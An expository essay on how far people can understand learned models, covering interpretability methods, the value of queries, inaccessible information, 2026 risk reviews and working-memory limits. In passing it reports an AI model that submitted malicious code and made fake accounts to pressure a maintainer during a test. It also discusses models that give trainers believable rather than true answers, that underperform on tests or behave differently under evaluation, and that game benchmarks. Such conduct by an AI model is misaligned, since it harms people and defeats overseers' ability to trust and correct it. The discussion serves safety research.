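# Limits of human comprehension of learned models

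## What it means to question a trained model and follow the answer

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain what a trained model computes and why it behaves as it does. A trained model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation whose numbers come from a learning process rather than a programmer. Anyone with the model's file can look up every number in it. Yet even computer scientists struggle to say why an AI system gives a certain output for a given input, as Beisbart notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This difficulty may pass as the science matures, or it may reflect a limit on what human minds can understand. Anyone who hopes to check a model by looking inside it would need quite different plans for these two cases.

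### Weights without understanding

A neural network takes in numbers, which may stand for words or pixels, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as a cut-off, before passing them on. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they differ from input to input. Training starts from weights that do nothing useful. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with examples and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

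People choose a model's architecture, training data and training procedure, but not what the weights end up doing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

In one sense, a model's published weights are already a perfect explanation of it, because they determine every output it will give. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) estimates how long a person would take to read them. A model with 7 billion weights, very small for 2026, comes to 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. Someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute, the average speed for English non-fiction, would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the file would take about 14 years. Memorizing it would be even less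 feasible, since the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

A deeper problem than reading speed is that someone who read the whole model would still not know why it refuses one request and grants another. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find this situation odd by the standards of other sciences. Physicists and biologists work with imprecise measurements, while researchers who study neural networks can measure exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part, yet still lack an explanation of the whole network.

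Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by its practical uses rather than by a feeling of insight. On their definition, a person understands a network's decision-making to the extent that knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

### Features, circuits and one small example

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal roles. Neurons, the units that each produce one activation, are an obvious but poor place to start, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains one suspected reason, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept cannot have its own neuron.

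Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally. A feature is often represented as a direction among the model's activations, a fixed pattern across many neurons. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. Its encoder turns them into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up directions from a large dictionary, one for each nonzero entry in the list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few nonzero entries. People (or other models) then look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a label such as "Texas". The rebuilding is never exact, and the part it misses stays unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model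 from Anthropic.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out one task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the clearest examples. The OpenAI team trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

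The whole circuit for matching a closing quotation mark to its opening one has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron activates at an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that moves information from one place in the text to another) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the point where the closing mark belongs. A positive value there produces a double mark, and a negative value produces a single one.

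The model still did the task when the team froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but its performance dropped sharply when they disabled the circuit's few nodes and left the rest alone. Each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and scaling the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable remains a challenge.

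### Queries, answers and what makes them good

A query is a question about a model that has a definite answer, whether or not anyone can find it. One example is "Does this model use the type of the opening mark when it closes a piece of text?" The answer is what an investigator reports, in this case "yes". The justification is what shows that the answer is right, in this case the circuit's wiring and the two knock-out tests. The justification can be far larger than the answer, since a one-word answer may rest on nine connections or nine billion.

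An answer or explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's internal steps. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues illustrates the difference. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin". It might have memorised the phrase, or it might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Both explanations predict the same word, so the output alone can't show which is right. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They concluded that the model does use the two-step route, alongside a shortcut. An explanation based only on memorisation would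 therefore predict the output correctly but get much of the mechanism wrong.

A complete explanation accounts for all of the model's behaviour within a stated range and precision. These limits must be stated because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, how much detail an explanation should have depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour needs less detail than someone who wants a guarantee.

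An explanation is intelligible if a person can follow it, given reasonable time, teaching and tools. This standard is generous, since it allows notebooks, software and a university course.

Older standards were stricter. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several meanings. One was simulatability, which requires that a person can contemplate the whole model at once. Given the input and the weights, the person should be able to step through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thought the limits of human capacity kept the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. He also noted that simple-looking methods can fail this test. A decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no questions) can grow so deep,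 or a weighted sum so long, that a compact neural network is easier to step through.

A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A branch in a medical decision tree, for example, might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned that these intuitive readings can be quite wrong. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

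Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, in effect ran a decomposability test on single weights. Their program sets one weight to zero, records where in a body of text the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The weight passes if restoring it only where the rule applies recovers at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than a quarter. The rule may cover at most half the text and must also work on text that the rule-writer never saw. In two sparse models, one of them from Gao and colleagues, about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary dense models. A pass shows when a weight matters, but not what it means. By this measure, ordinary networks are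 hardly decomposable into individual weights, and the search for features is an attempt to find parts that do better.

Lipton contrasted both standards with post hoc explanation, which gives a reason after the fact without showing the mechanism. People explain themselves this way all the time. He thought such explanations could be useful, but a system that learns to satisfy its audience may produce ones that are plausible and false.

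### Three ways to be out of reach

Some answers are too long for a person to follow. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a paper on designing models that people can read, gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and". Such a rule can be well defined, but no human can meaningfully process it. A full list of a model's weights has the same problem on a larger scale. Suzuki and Wang accordingly treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for intelligibility, which seems right, since a short message in an unknown code can't be understood either.

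Other answers might be short but use concepts that people lack. If a physician in 1700 had been told that a patient's immune system was destroying the cells that make her insulin, the statement would have been true but useless to him until he was taught the concepts behind it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that researchers could face a similar problem with language models. They might find a representation, measure when it is active and establish what happens when they change it, without being able to say what it represents. Whether trained models contain such representations is, they say, an empirical question. A concept that a model uses and people do not yet have is a machine concept. Whether any machine concepts are also alien concepts, which people could not acquire even with teaching and tools, is a further dispute.

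The remaining obstacle is that nobody thinks to ask the question. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to look for research ideas of roughly this sort. It separately scores whether a combination of ideas makes a coherent research direction and how likely existing research communities are to come up with it, then favours combinations that are coherent but unlikely. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, people can understand such an idea once somebody states it. But in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) argues that natural selection gave humans only as much cognition as they needed to survive, and that their language and mathematics are severely limited as a result. He suggests there may be matters they can never conceive of at all.

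Failing to think of the right question is also a practical concern for people inspecting a model. Monitors check for deception, manipulation or harmful intent because people already have those concepts. More reading or a better teacher will not help inspectors find a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

### The argument for pessimism

These distinctions allow a fairly precise statement of the case that human understanding will fall short:

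1. The questions that matter most about a model depend on much of what it has learned.
2. Some of those questions have no answer in a form that people can follow.
3. An answer that people cannot follow is of no use to them.

So interpretability fails where it matters most.

Premise 1 is appealing because twelve nodes determine which quotation mark comes next, while whether a model would ever help someone build a weapon, or would behave differently when unobserved, seems to depend on much more of the model. It would count against the premise if important questions turned out to depend on a small part of the model that researchers can isolate, remove and test, or if researchers could replace a broad question with a narrower one without losing anything they cared about.

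Premise 2 says that no intelligible form exists, not just that nobody has found one, so the failures of present tools cannot establish it alone. It also doesn't follow from premise 1, since the temperature of a gas depends on all of its molecules and is still a single number. The strong form of explanatory optimism directly denies premise 2. It says that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of such a system, a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi state without arguing for its truth. Their weaker version covers only most of the important behaviour, so it can be true together with premise 2, but it would shrink the conclusion considerably. More modest evidence would also count, such as a record of machine concepts that people learned once somebody taught them, or of long answers that researchers shortened without losing what the asker needed.

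Cases where people do well by relying on what they cannot follow would count against premise 3. The natural candidate is AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has produced structures for more than 200 million of them, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies people in believing its next prediction. But whether the example counts against the premise depends on what "follow" covers, since biologists can follow the answer, a shape, but not the computation that led to it. They also have measured structures to compare it with. The strongest evidence against premise 3 would be cases where an answer about a model proves reliable although people can follow neither its justification nor any independent check.

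## Which questions about a model matter most

Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument is that the most important questions about a model depend on much of what it has learned. Testing this premise requires first deciding which questions are important, and people who inspect models ask several different kinds.

### Five kinds of query

An incident in the summer of 2026 raised all of these questions at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real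 people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, though the institute says no harm resulted.

"Why did it do that?" is a question about one output. Sharkey and colleagues describe a thread of interpretability research that grew up around such questions as networks became larger. That research produced attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Mechanistic interpretability grew out of the broader question of how a model solves a general class of problems.

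People can also ask what would have changed the output. They can often find out by altering the input and running the model again, without looking inside it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, which anyone could discover by cropping out the fingers. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a similar test of Mythos 5. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the rate of attack did not fall.

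Other questions concern what a model knows, meaning the information it represents and can use. When the institute separately asked Mythos 5 about attacking, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm is a poor explanation of what it did.

A model's aims are the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about in varied circumstances, by whatever means are available. The actions of Mythos 5 would fit either a model that pursues any assigned task too hard or one with some further goal. The two might behave very differently in the next situation, so a developer would want to know which one it had.

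Lastly, someone might ask whether any input would make the model do a given thing. One example is enough to show that the answer is yes, but showing that it is no requires ruling out every input, including those nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10<sup>470</sup> different inputs of just 100 tokens, so nobody can test them all.

### What an answer is worth

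Decision theory offers a way to compare such questions by how much their answers would improve a decision. That improvement is the expected result of choosing after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

Suppose a company must decide whether to deploy a model. Deploying gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not, and the company thinks there is a 2% chance that it is unsafe. Without further information, deploying has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, while withholding the model is worth 0, so the company withholds it. Now suppose the company can get a perfectly reliable answer to "Is it safe?" before deciding. There is a 98% chance that the answer is "yes", in which case the company deploys and gains 10. Otherwise it withholds the model and loses nothing. This raises the expected value from 0 to 9.8, so the answer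 is worth 9.8.

That answer is one bit long, and no other answer about the model could be more useful for this decision. Its justification may be vast, because "safe" here covers everything the model might do in use. Knowledge of the twelve-node circuit for closing quotation marks is much more detailed, but it doesn't help this company, which would withhold the model with or without it.

The company can benefit from the answer without following the justification, but it needs to know how often such answers are wrong. A test that passes a fraction *m* of unsafe models and never fails a safe one is worth 9.8 − 20*m*. It is worth 7.8 if it misses one unsafe model in ten, and nothing if it misses half, because a pass would then leave the chance of danger slightly above 1%, about the point where deploying stops being worthwhile.

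Narrow questions about a model are sometimes more valuable than broad ones. Park (2026) argues for them in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on why the United States should keep funding mathematicians. When a system recommends something with serious consequences, he argues, someone must be able to ask what it optimised, what evidence it left out, which failures remain plausible and whether it answered the question it was asked. These questions are about a single recommendation. A general deciding whether to act on it may find them more useful than any verdict on the model as a whole, and the answers to some of them might depend on only a small part of the model. The company's question about deployment is a better candidate for premise 1.

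### Settling for "rarely"

The deployment question is easier to answer if we ask how often the model will do something terrible instead of whether it ever will, because testers can estimate a rate by sampling. If they run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three million trials without a failure would support a rate below one in a million. For a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day, this still allows up to 100 failures daily.

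The calculation also assumes that the trials are representative of real use. That assumption fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and running more trials would not fix this.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the rate from the model's weights instead. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, gives the guiding rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's most developed method estimates the average output of a simple layered network that receives random inputs. It starts from the statistics of the inputs and calculates the statistics of each layer's activations in turn until it reaches the output. For most random settings of the weights, this takes less computation than running samples to the same accuracy.

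Training gives a network's weights structure that a random network lacks, and an estimator that ignores this structure can be badly wrong. According to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. If the plan worked, it could estimate the probability of a catastrophic behaviour that had never appeared in testing.

The same post contains what looks like an argument for premise 1. ARC calls it an extremely bad approach to rule out deception by checking that no individual neuron is deceptive, because deception would arise from how the components interact. That seems right, but it does not establish the premise, because an interaction that can't be seen in any one component can still involve a very small share of the network. The quotation-mark circuit, for example, has twelve parts and works only through their interaction.

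### Inaccessible information

Questions about what a model knows raise a different difficulty. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that is good at predicting what a woman called Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what she says. To predict well, the model may have built a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking, but the trainers have no way to check that.

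Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, using other accessible information. He also counts any other information provided by the simplest model that gives the checkable answers. For example, a model that learned to forecast the next day might also be able to forecast the next month, though he was unsure it would. All other information is inaccessible. This probably includes a person's thoughts, since a model can use its representation of them to predict what the person will say without having any mechanism for describing them.

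The obvious remedy, training the model to describe them, could reward dishonest models as well as honest ones. The trainers could reward the model for being right on questions they can check and for being plausible and consistent on the rest. An honest model would do well, but so would a model that works out which reply will score best. That model would answer checkable questions truthfully, but on a question the trainers can't check, such as "Is Alice happy?", it would give whatever answer they would find most believable.

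The score-seeking model never does worse than the honest one, and it does better wherever the truth sounds wrong to the trainers. It may also be simpler. The honest model needs a way to translate its representations into words, while the other only needs to replace each question with a question about its trainers, whom it already understands. So ordinary training gives no reason to expect the honest one. (Researchers now call the search for a better method eliciting latent knowledge.)

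Christiano thought this could matter a great deal because inaccessible information may confer an advantage. He compared people who use only what they can check to a company that makes every decision by running trials on easily measured outcomes. The company would let its code become unmaintainable, use up its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators, because its trials wouldn't measure any of these. An AI system that planned with everything it knew could outcompete such a company. He also thought people were at a disadvantage because getting good results from AI requires access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going. A dangerous system only needs some long-term goal that its training can specify, as long as gaining influence helps achieve it.

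Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical society that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. It trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network learns to forecast the planets accurately. People can easily check the forecasts, but they still don't know the law of gravitation. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for the Alignment Newsletter, read Flint as making a general argument against judging models only by their inputs and outputs, in which case the solution is to understand how the model works. This is a fair objection to the word "inaccessible", though it assumes that people will be able to read the model's representation directly. Christiano defined the word by what training and checking can draw out, and someone who can read the representation needs neither.

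Shah himself doubted that much information would stay out of reach. People reason fairly well about things they can't check, using habits they formed on things they can, and he thought AI systems were reasonably likely to do the same. The main danger would then come from systems that reason well towards the wrong goal. His argument is partly convincing, but even if all of a model's uncheckable answers were true, they would be of little help to users who had no way to tell them from plausible inventions.

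The post reports no experiments, and Christiano presented it as a clarification of the problem. It also supports premise 1 less than it first appears to. "Alice is unhappy" is a short sentence that anyone can follow, and it might rest on a small part of the model. The difficulty is that people have no way to check it.

One of Christiano's examples comes closer to the premise. A programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, but be unable to explain why beyond saying that the feeling is one of many intuitions, built up over years, that have usually been right. If a model makes judgements this way, each one could draw on much of what the model has learned, and there may be no short explanation of why it is right.

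### A risk assessment from 2026

A very important question about a model is how likely it is to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that it acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers this danger, among others, for the company's own models, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

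The argument for this rating consists of eight claims. One, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. Several are about aims, including the claim that unnoticed, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. According to others, safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved.

Assessing the claim about unnoticed misalignment requires the most knowledge of the models' aims. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training, the particular training that these models received, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. The first three are mostly evidence about how a model was produced and how similar models turned out. Findings from inside the models would belong in the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests. The overall case does not depend on an explanation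 of how the models choose what to do.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

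Jurkovic and colleagues thus relied largely on what the models could do rather than what they aimed at. This was sensible, because if a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, the person deciding whether to use it does not need to know whether it aims to. Testing ability is also easier than establishing aims, and it requires no theory of the model's internal workings.

But the substitution only works while models remain limited, and that may not be for long. In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, this time with access to extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A model might also deliberately do badly on ability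 tests. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes.

Other developers are in much the same position. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's methods as fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

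All this shows that people currently answer the most important questions about a model with little information from inside it. But this is weak evidence for premise 1, because researchers would be in the same position whether a model's aims were spread across billions of weights or controlled by a compact mechanism that nobody had found yet.

### How far the premise holds

The premise is most convincing for claims that a model will never do something. Any part of the network might contribute to an exception, so a proof from the weights has to account for all of them. Some of these claims are still easy to guarantee without knowing anything about the weights. For example, a developer can ensure that a chatbot never shows its users a particular password by adding a filter that deletes it. No such filter exists for "never helps anyone build a weapon", because recognising every form of help takes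 much of the model's own knowledge.

Whether the premise holds for questions about a model's aims is an open empirical question. There is no general reason to believe it holds for questions about a single output or a single piece of knowledge, and these are sometimes the questions that matter most.

How much a query matters also depends on circumstances outside the model. Suppose the company in the earlier example finds safeguards that cut the loss from an unsafe model from 1,000 to 100. Deploying without an answer is now worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, and a perfect answer would raise this to 9.8. The answer is therefore worth 2 instead of 9.8, although the model is no easier to understand. Developers can reduce their need for the hardest answers by limiting the damage a model can do. They would still have to know that the safeguards hold against that model, and the METR reviewers had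 doubts about this.

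## How much of an explanation a person can follow

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that some important questions about a model have no answer that people can follow. Whether this is true depends on people as well as models. Psychologists have measured how many things a person can keep in mind and combine, and computer scientists have tested how well people use explanations of simple models. The numbers are low, but they measure what one person can do at one moment, and are weak evidence of what the same person could learn in ten years.

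### Four chunks

Working memory keeps a few items available while a person thinks about them. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can remember about seven "chunks" in short tests. Nelson Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit averages about four chunks.

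A chunk is a group of items that someone treats as a single unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for anyone who recognises the groups. The limit on how many chunks a person can remember at once shows up clearly only when experimenters stop people from forming bigger chunks or repeating the items to themselves. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes one such experiment by Chen and Cowan. People recalled about three chunks whether each chunk was one word or a well-learned pair of words, so they recalled about twice as many words with pairs.

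The exact capacity of working memory is uncertain. People can recall around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the resource that limits recall. All the estimates, however, are far smaller than the number of parts in a neural network.

Practice doesn't seem to raise the limit either. In Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found*, Cowan describes a man who could repeat up to 80 digits in order but only about seven words, like everyone else. *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance* reports a similar result for pictures. People often remember meaningful objects better than simple ones, which some researchers had taken as a sign of extra capacity. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters reused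 the same meaningful objects from trial to trial, and they attributed the advantage to long-term memory.

Expertise mostly changes how much each chunk contains. Someone who works with these networks every day may hold "an attention head copies the type of the opening mark" as one chunk, which leaves room for three more, while a newcomer has to hold it as several unfamiliar ideas.

### Variables that interact

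Remembering four separate things is easier than working out how they affect one another. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested the harder task in *How many variables can humans process?* In each problem, participants had to complete a written description so that it matched a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading this kind of data.

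One topic was cake. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If the difference between the flavours also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way. Every variable had two values, so a three-way problem needed 8 bars, a four-way problem 16 and a five-way problem 32.

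Problems with more bars also take more reading, so the researchers compared each harder problem with a pair of easier ones. For example, they compared a three-way problem with two two-way problems that together had 8 bars and about the same amount of text. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems. On the five-way problem, these experienced participants did no better than chance.

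Halford recalled in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that participants working on the four-way problems made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". He concluded that people would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world, but that goes well beyond the experiment. Mathematicians regularly use algebra to work with five-dimensional spaces, although they can't picture them.

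A person can do something similar with the bar graphs, using a pencil to subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, then subtracting those in pairs to get 8, and so on until one number is left. That number is the size of the five-way interaction. Finding it takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. The person may have no feel for the pattern as a whole, but they have the right answer and can check every step. This is quite useful under Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition of understanding, which is based on what a person can predict or control.

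Halford was also concerned that a worker with too many variables to consider may stop, or may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. For someone inspecting a model, simplifying is more worrying than stopping, because a simplified account of a circuit can look like a complete explanation.

*Planning Following Stroke* applies Halford's theory to patients' ability to plan and describes two ways of reducing the load. Segmentation splits a task into parts that a person can do one after another, as with the subtractions. Conceptual chunking turns several variables into one. For example, speed is a relation between distance and time, but a driver can read it as the position of a pointer on a dial. However, the driver can't work out from the dial alone how speed would change if the distance or the time were different.

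Feature labels have the same advantage and the same drawback. The label "Texas" lets a reader follow how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin in two steps, but it hides the long list of things that activate the feature and everything else the feature influences. A reader can examine these details, but must first suspect that something in them matters.

### People using explanations

Two sets of experiments from before 2020 tested how people handle explanations of different sizes. They are dated as AI research because their models were small enough to fit on a screen, but people's ability to follow an explanation has changed little since then.

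*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how people used sets of if-then rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given one was correct, or say whether changing one fact would change that answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed results from 367, mainly excluding those who failed the practice questions. The table shows the extra time participants took to answer correctly.

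| Change to the rules | Range tested | Extra time for each addition |
|---|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | 1 to 5 | about 6 seconds |
| One more line | 2 to 10 | about 1 second |
| One more term in each line's output | 2 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 2 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not statistically significant |

New concepts thus slowed participants by far the most. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own named definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. One likely reason the names didn't help, as chunks are supposed to, is that participants had only just met them and still had to look them up. Participants did not spend long enough with the concepts to show whether the names would have helped later.

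None of the changes in the table had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told participants to put accuracy first, so any difficulty showed up as longer response times. The type of question did affect accuracy. People were worse at saying whether a changed fact would alter the verdict than at predicting a recommendation, which matters because one of the most common questions about a model is what would have changed its output.

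Length and interaction are different obstacles. Longer rules took readers a few more seconds, since a reader can scan for the line that applies and ignore the rest. In Halford's results, by contrast, experts could only guess once a fifth interacting variable was added. A patient person can apply even a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" by checking them one at a time, though they would probably struggle to say what the rule means as a whole.

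In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of its inputs. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights. All the versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

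People who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers also did not find that people followed the two-input model with visible weights more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them.

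The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, participants who could see the model's weights, including this one, corrected the error less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. In a third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and the researchers no longer found the disadvantage. In the fourth, the disadvantage disappeared for participants who saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual.

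This pattern fits the researchers' suggestion that the extra detail distracted people from the strange apartment. It does not suggest that eight weights are beyond human understanding, since anyone with a calculator could have reproduced the model's predictions exactly. The result suggests that publishing a model's workings may not by itself make people better at catching its errors, but it is poor evidence for premise 2, which allows people time and tools.

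In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults evenly. With eight equally likely faults, a test that separates four from the other four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. A learning program had learned this strategy as a handful of short logical rules, which language models translated into plain English.

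The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 also read short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes, or finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. However, language models acting as judges had scored the same system's explanations of a game and a sorting method above hand-made ones that had successfully taught people in earlier studies.

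One result suggested that explanations could help. Among the 56 people who did well on their first problem, those given the short expert explanations outscored both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation. Ai and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. They point out that the experts stated the core rule briefly, while the language models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote at length, and that in earlier work explanations did harm when they took more effort than solving the problem unaided. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may teach better, though a high score from an AI judge would not be enough to establish that.

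### From eight weights to a billion

The largest model in these experiments had eight weights. A model with a billion weights, which is small by today's standards, holds 16 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. Reading one weight per second without sleeping would take a person about 32 years.

Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that too much information overwhelms the reader, so explanations can't grow along with models and must compress them more and more. By the estimate Suzuki and Wang use for English prose, a 500-word explanation carries about 16,000 bits, which is a millionth of the information in the billion-weight model and would be a billionth of that in a model a thousand times larger.

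Sarkar infers that explanations of larger models must lose more detail and move further away from the predictions they explain. Detail must be lost because the amount a person can follow doesn't grow with the model, but how much the loss matters depends on the question. Sarkar gives the example of the standard equations of fluid flow, which work well although they ignore the particles that make up fluids. Suzuki and Wang prove that a completely faithful explanation of a good model in a complex environment has to be long, but many questions require much less detail.

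### Getting past the limits

People rarely try to understand anything complicated with working memory alone. The quotation-mark circuit from Gao and colleagues has several times more parts than anyone can keep in mind at once, but a reader can trace it on a diagram one connection at a time and soon come to think of it as two steps, finding the opening mark and copying its type. The researchers found the circuit by using software to remove the parts of the network that made no difference to the task, which left them with something they could draw, rather than by reading through the whole network.

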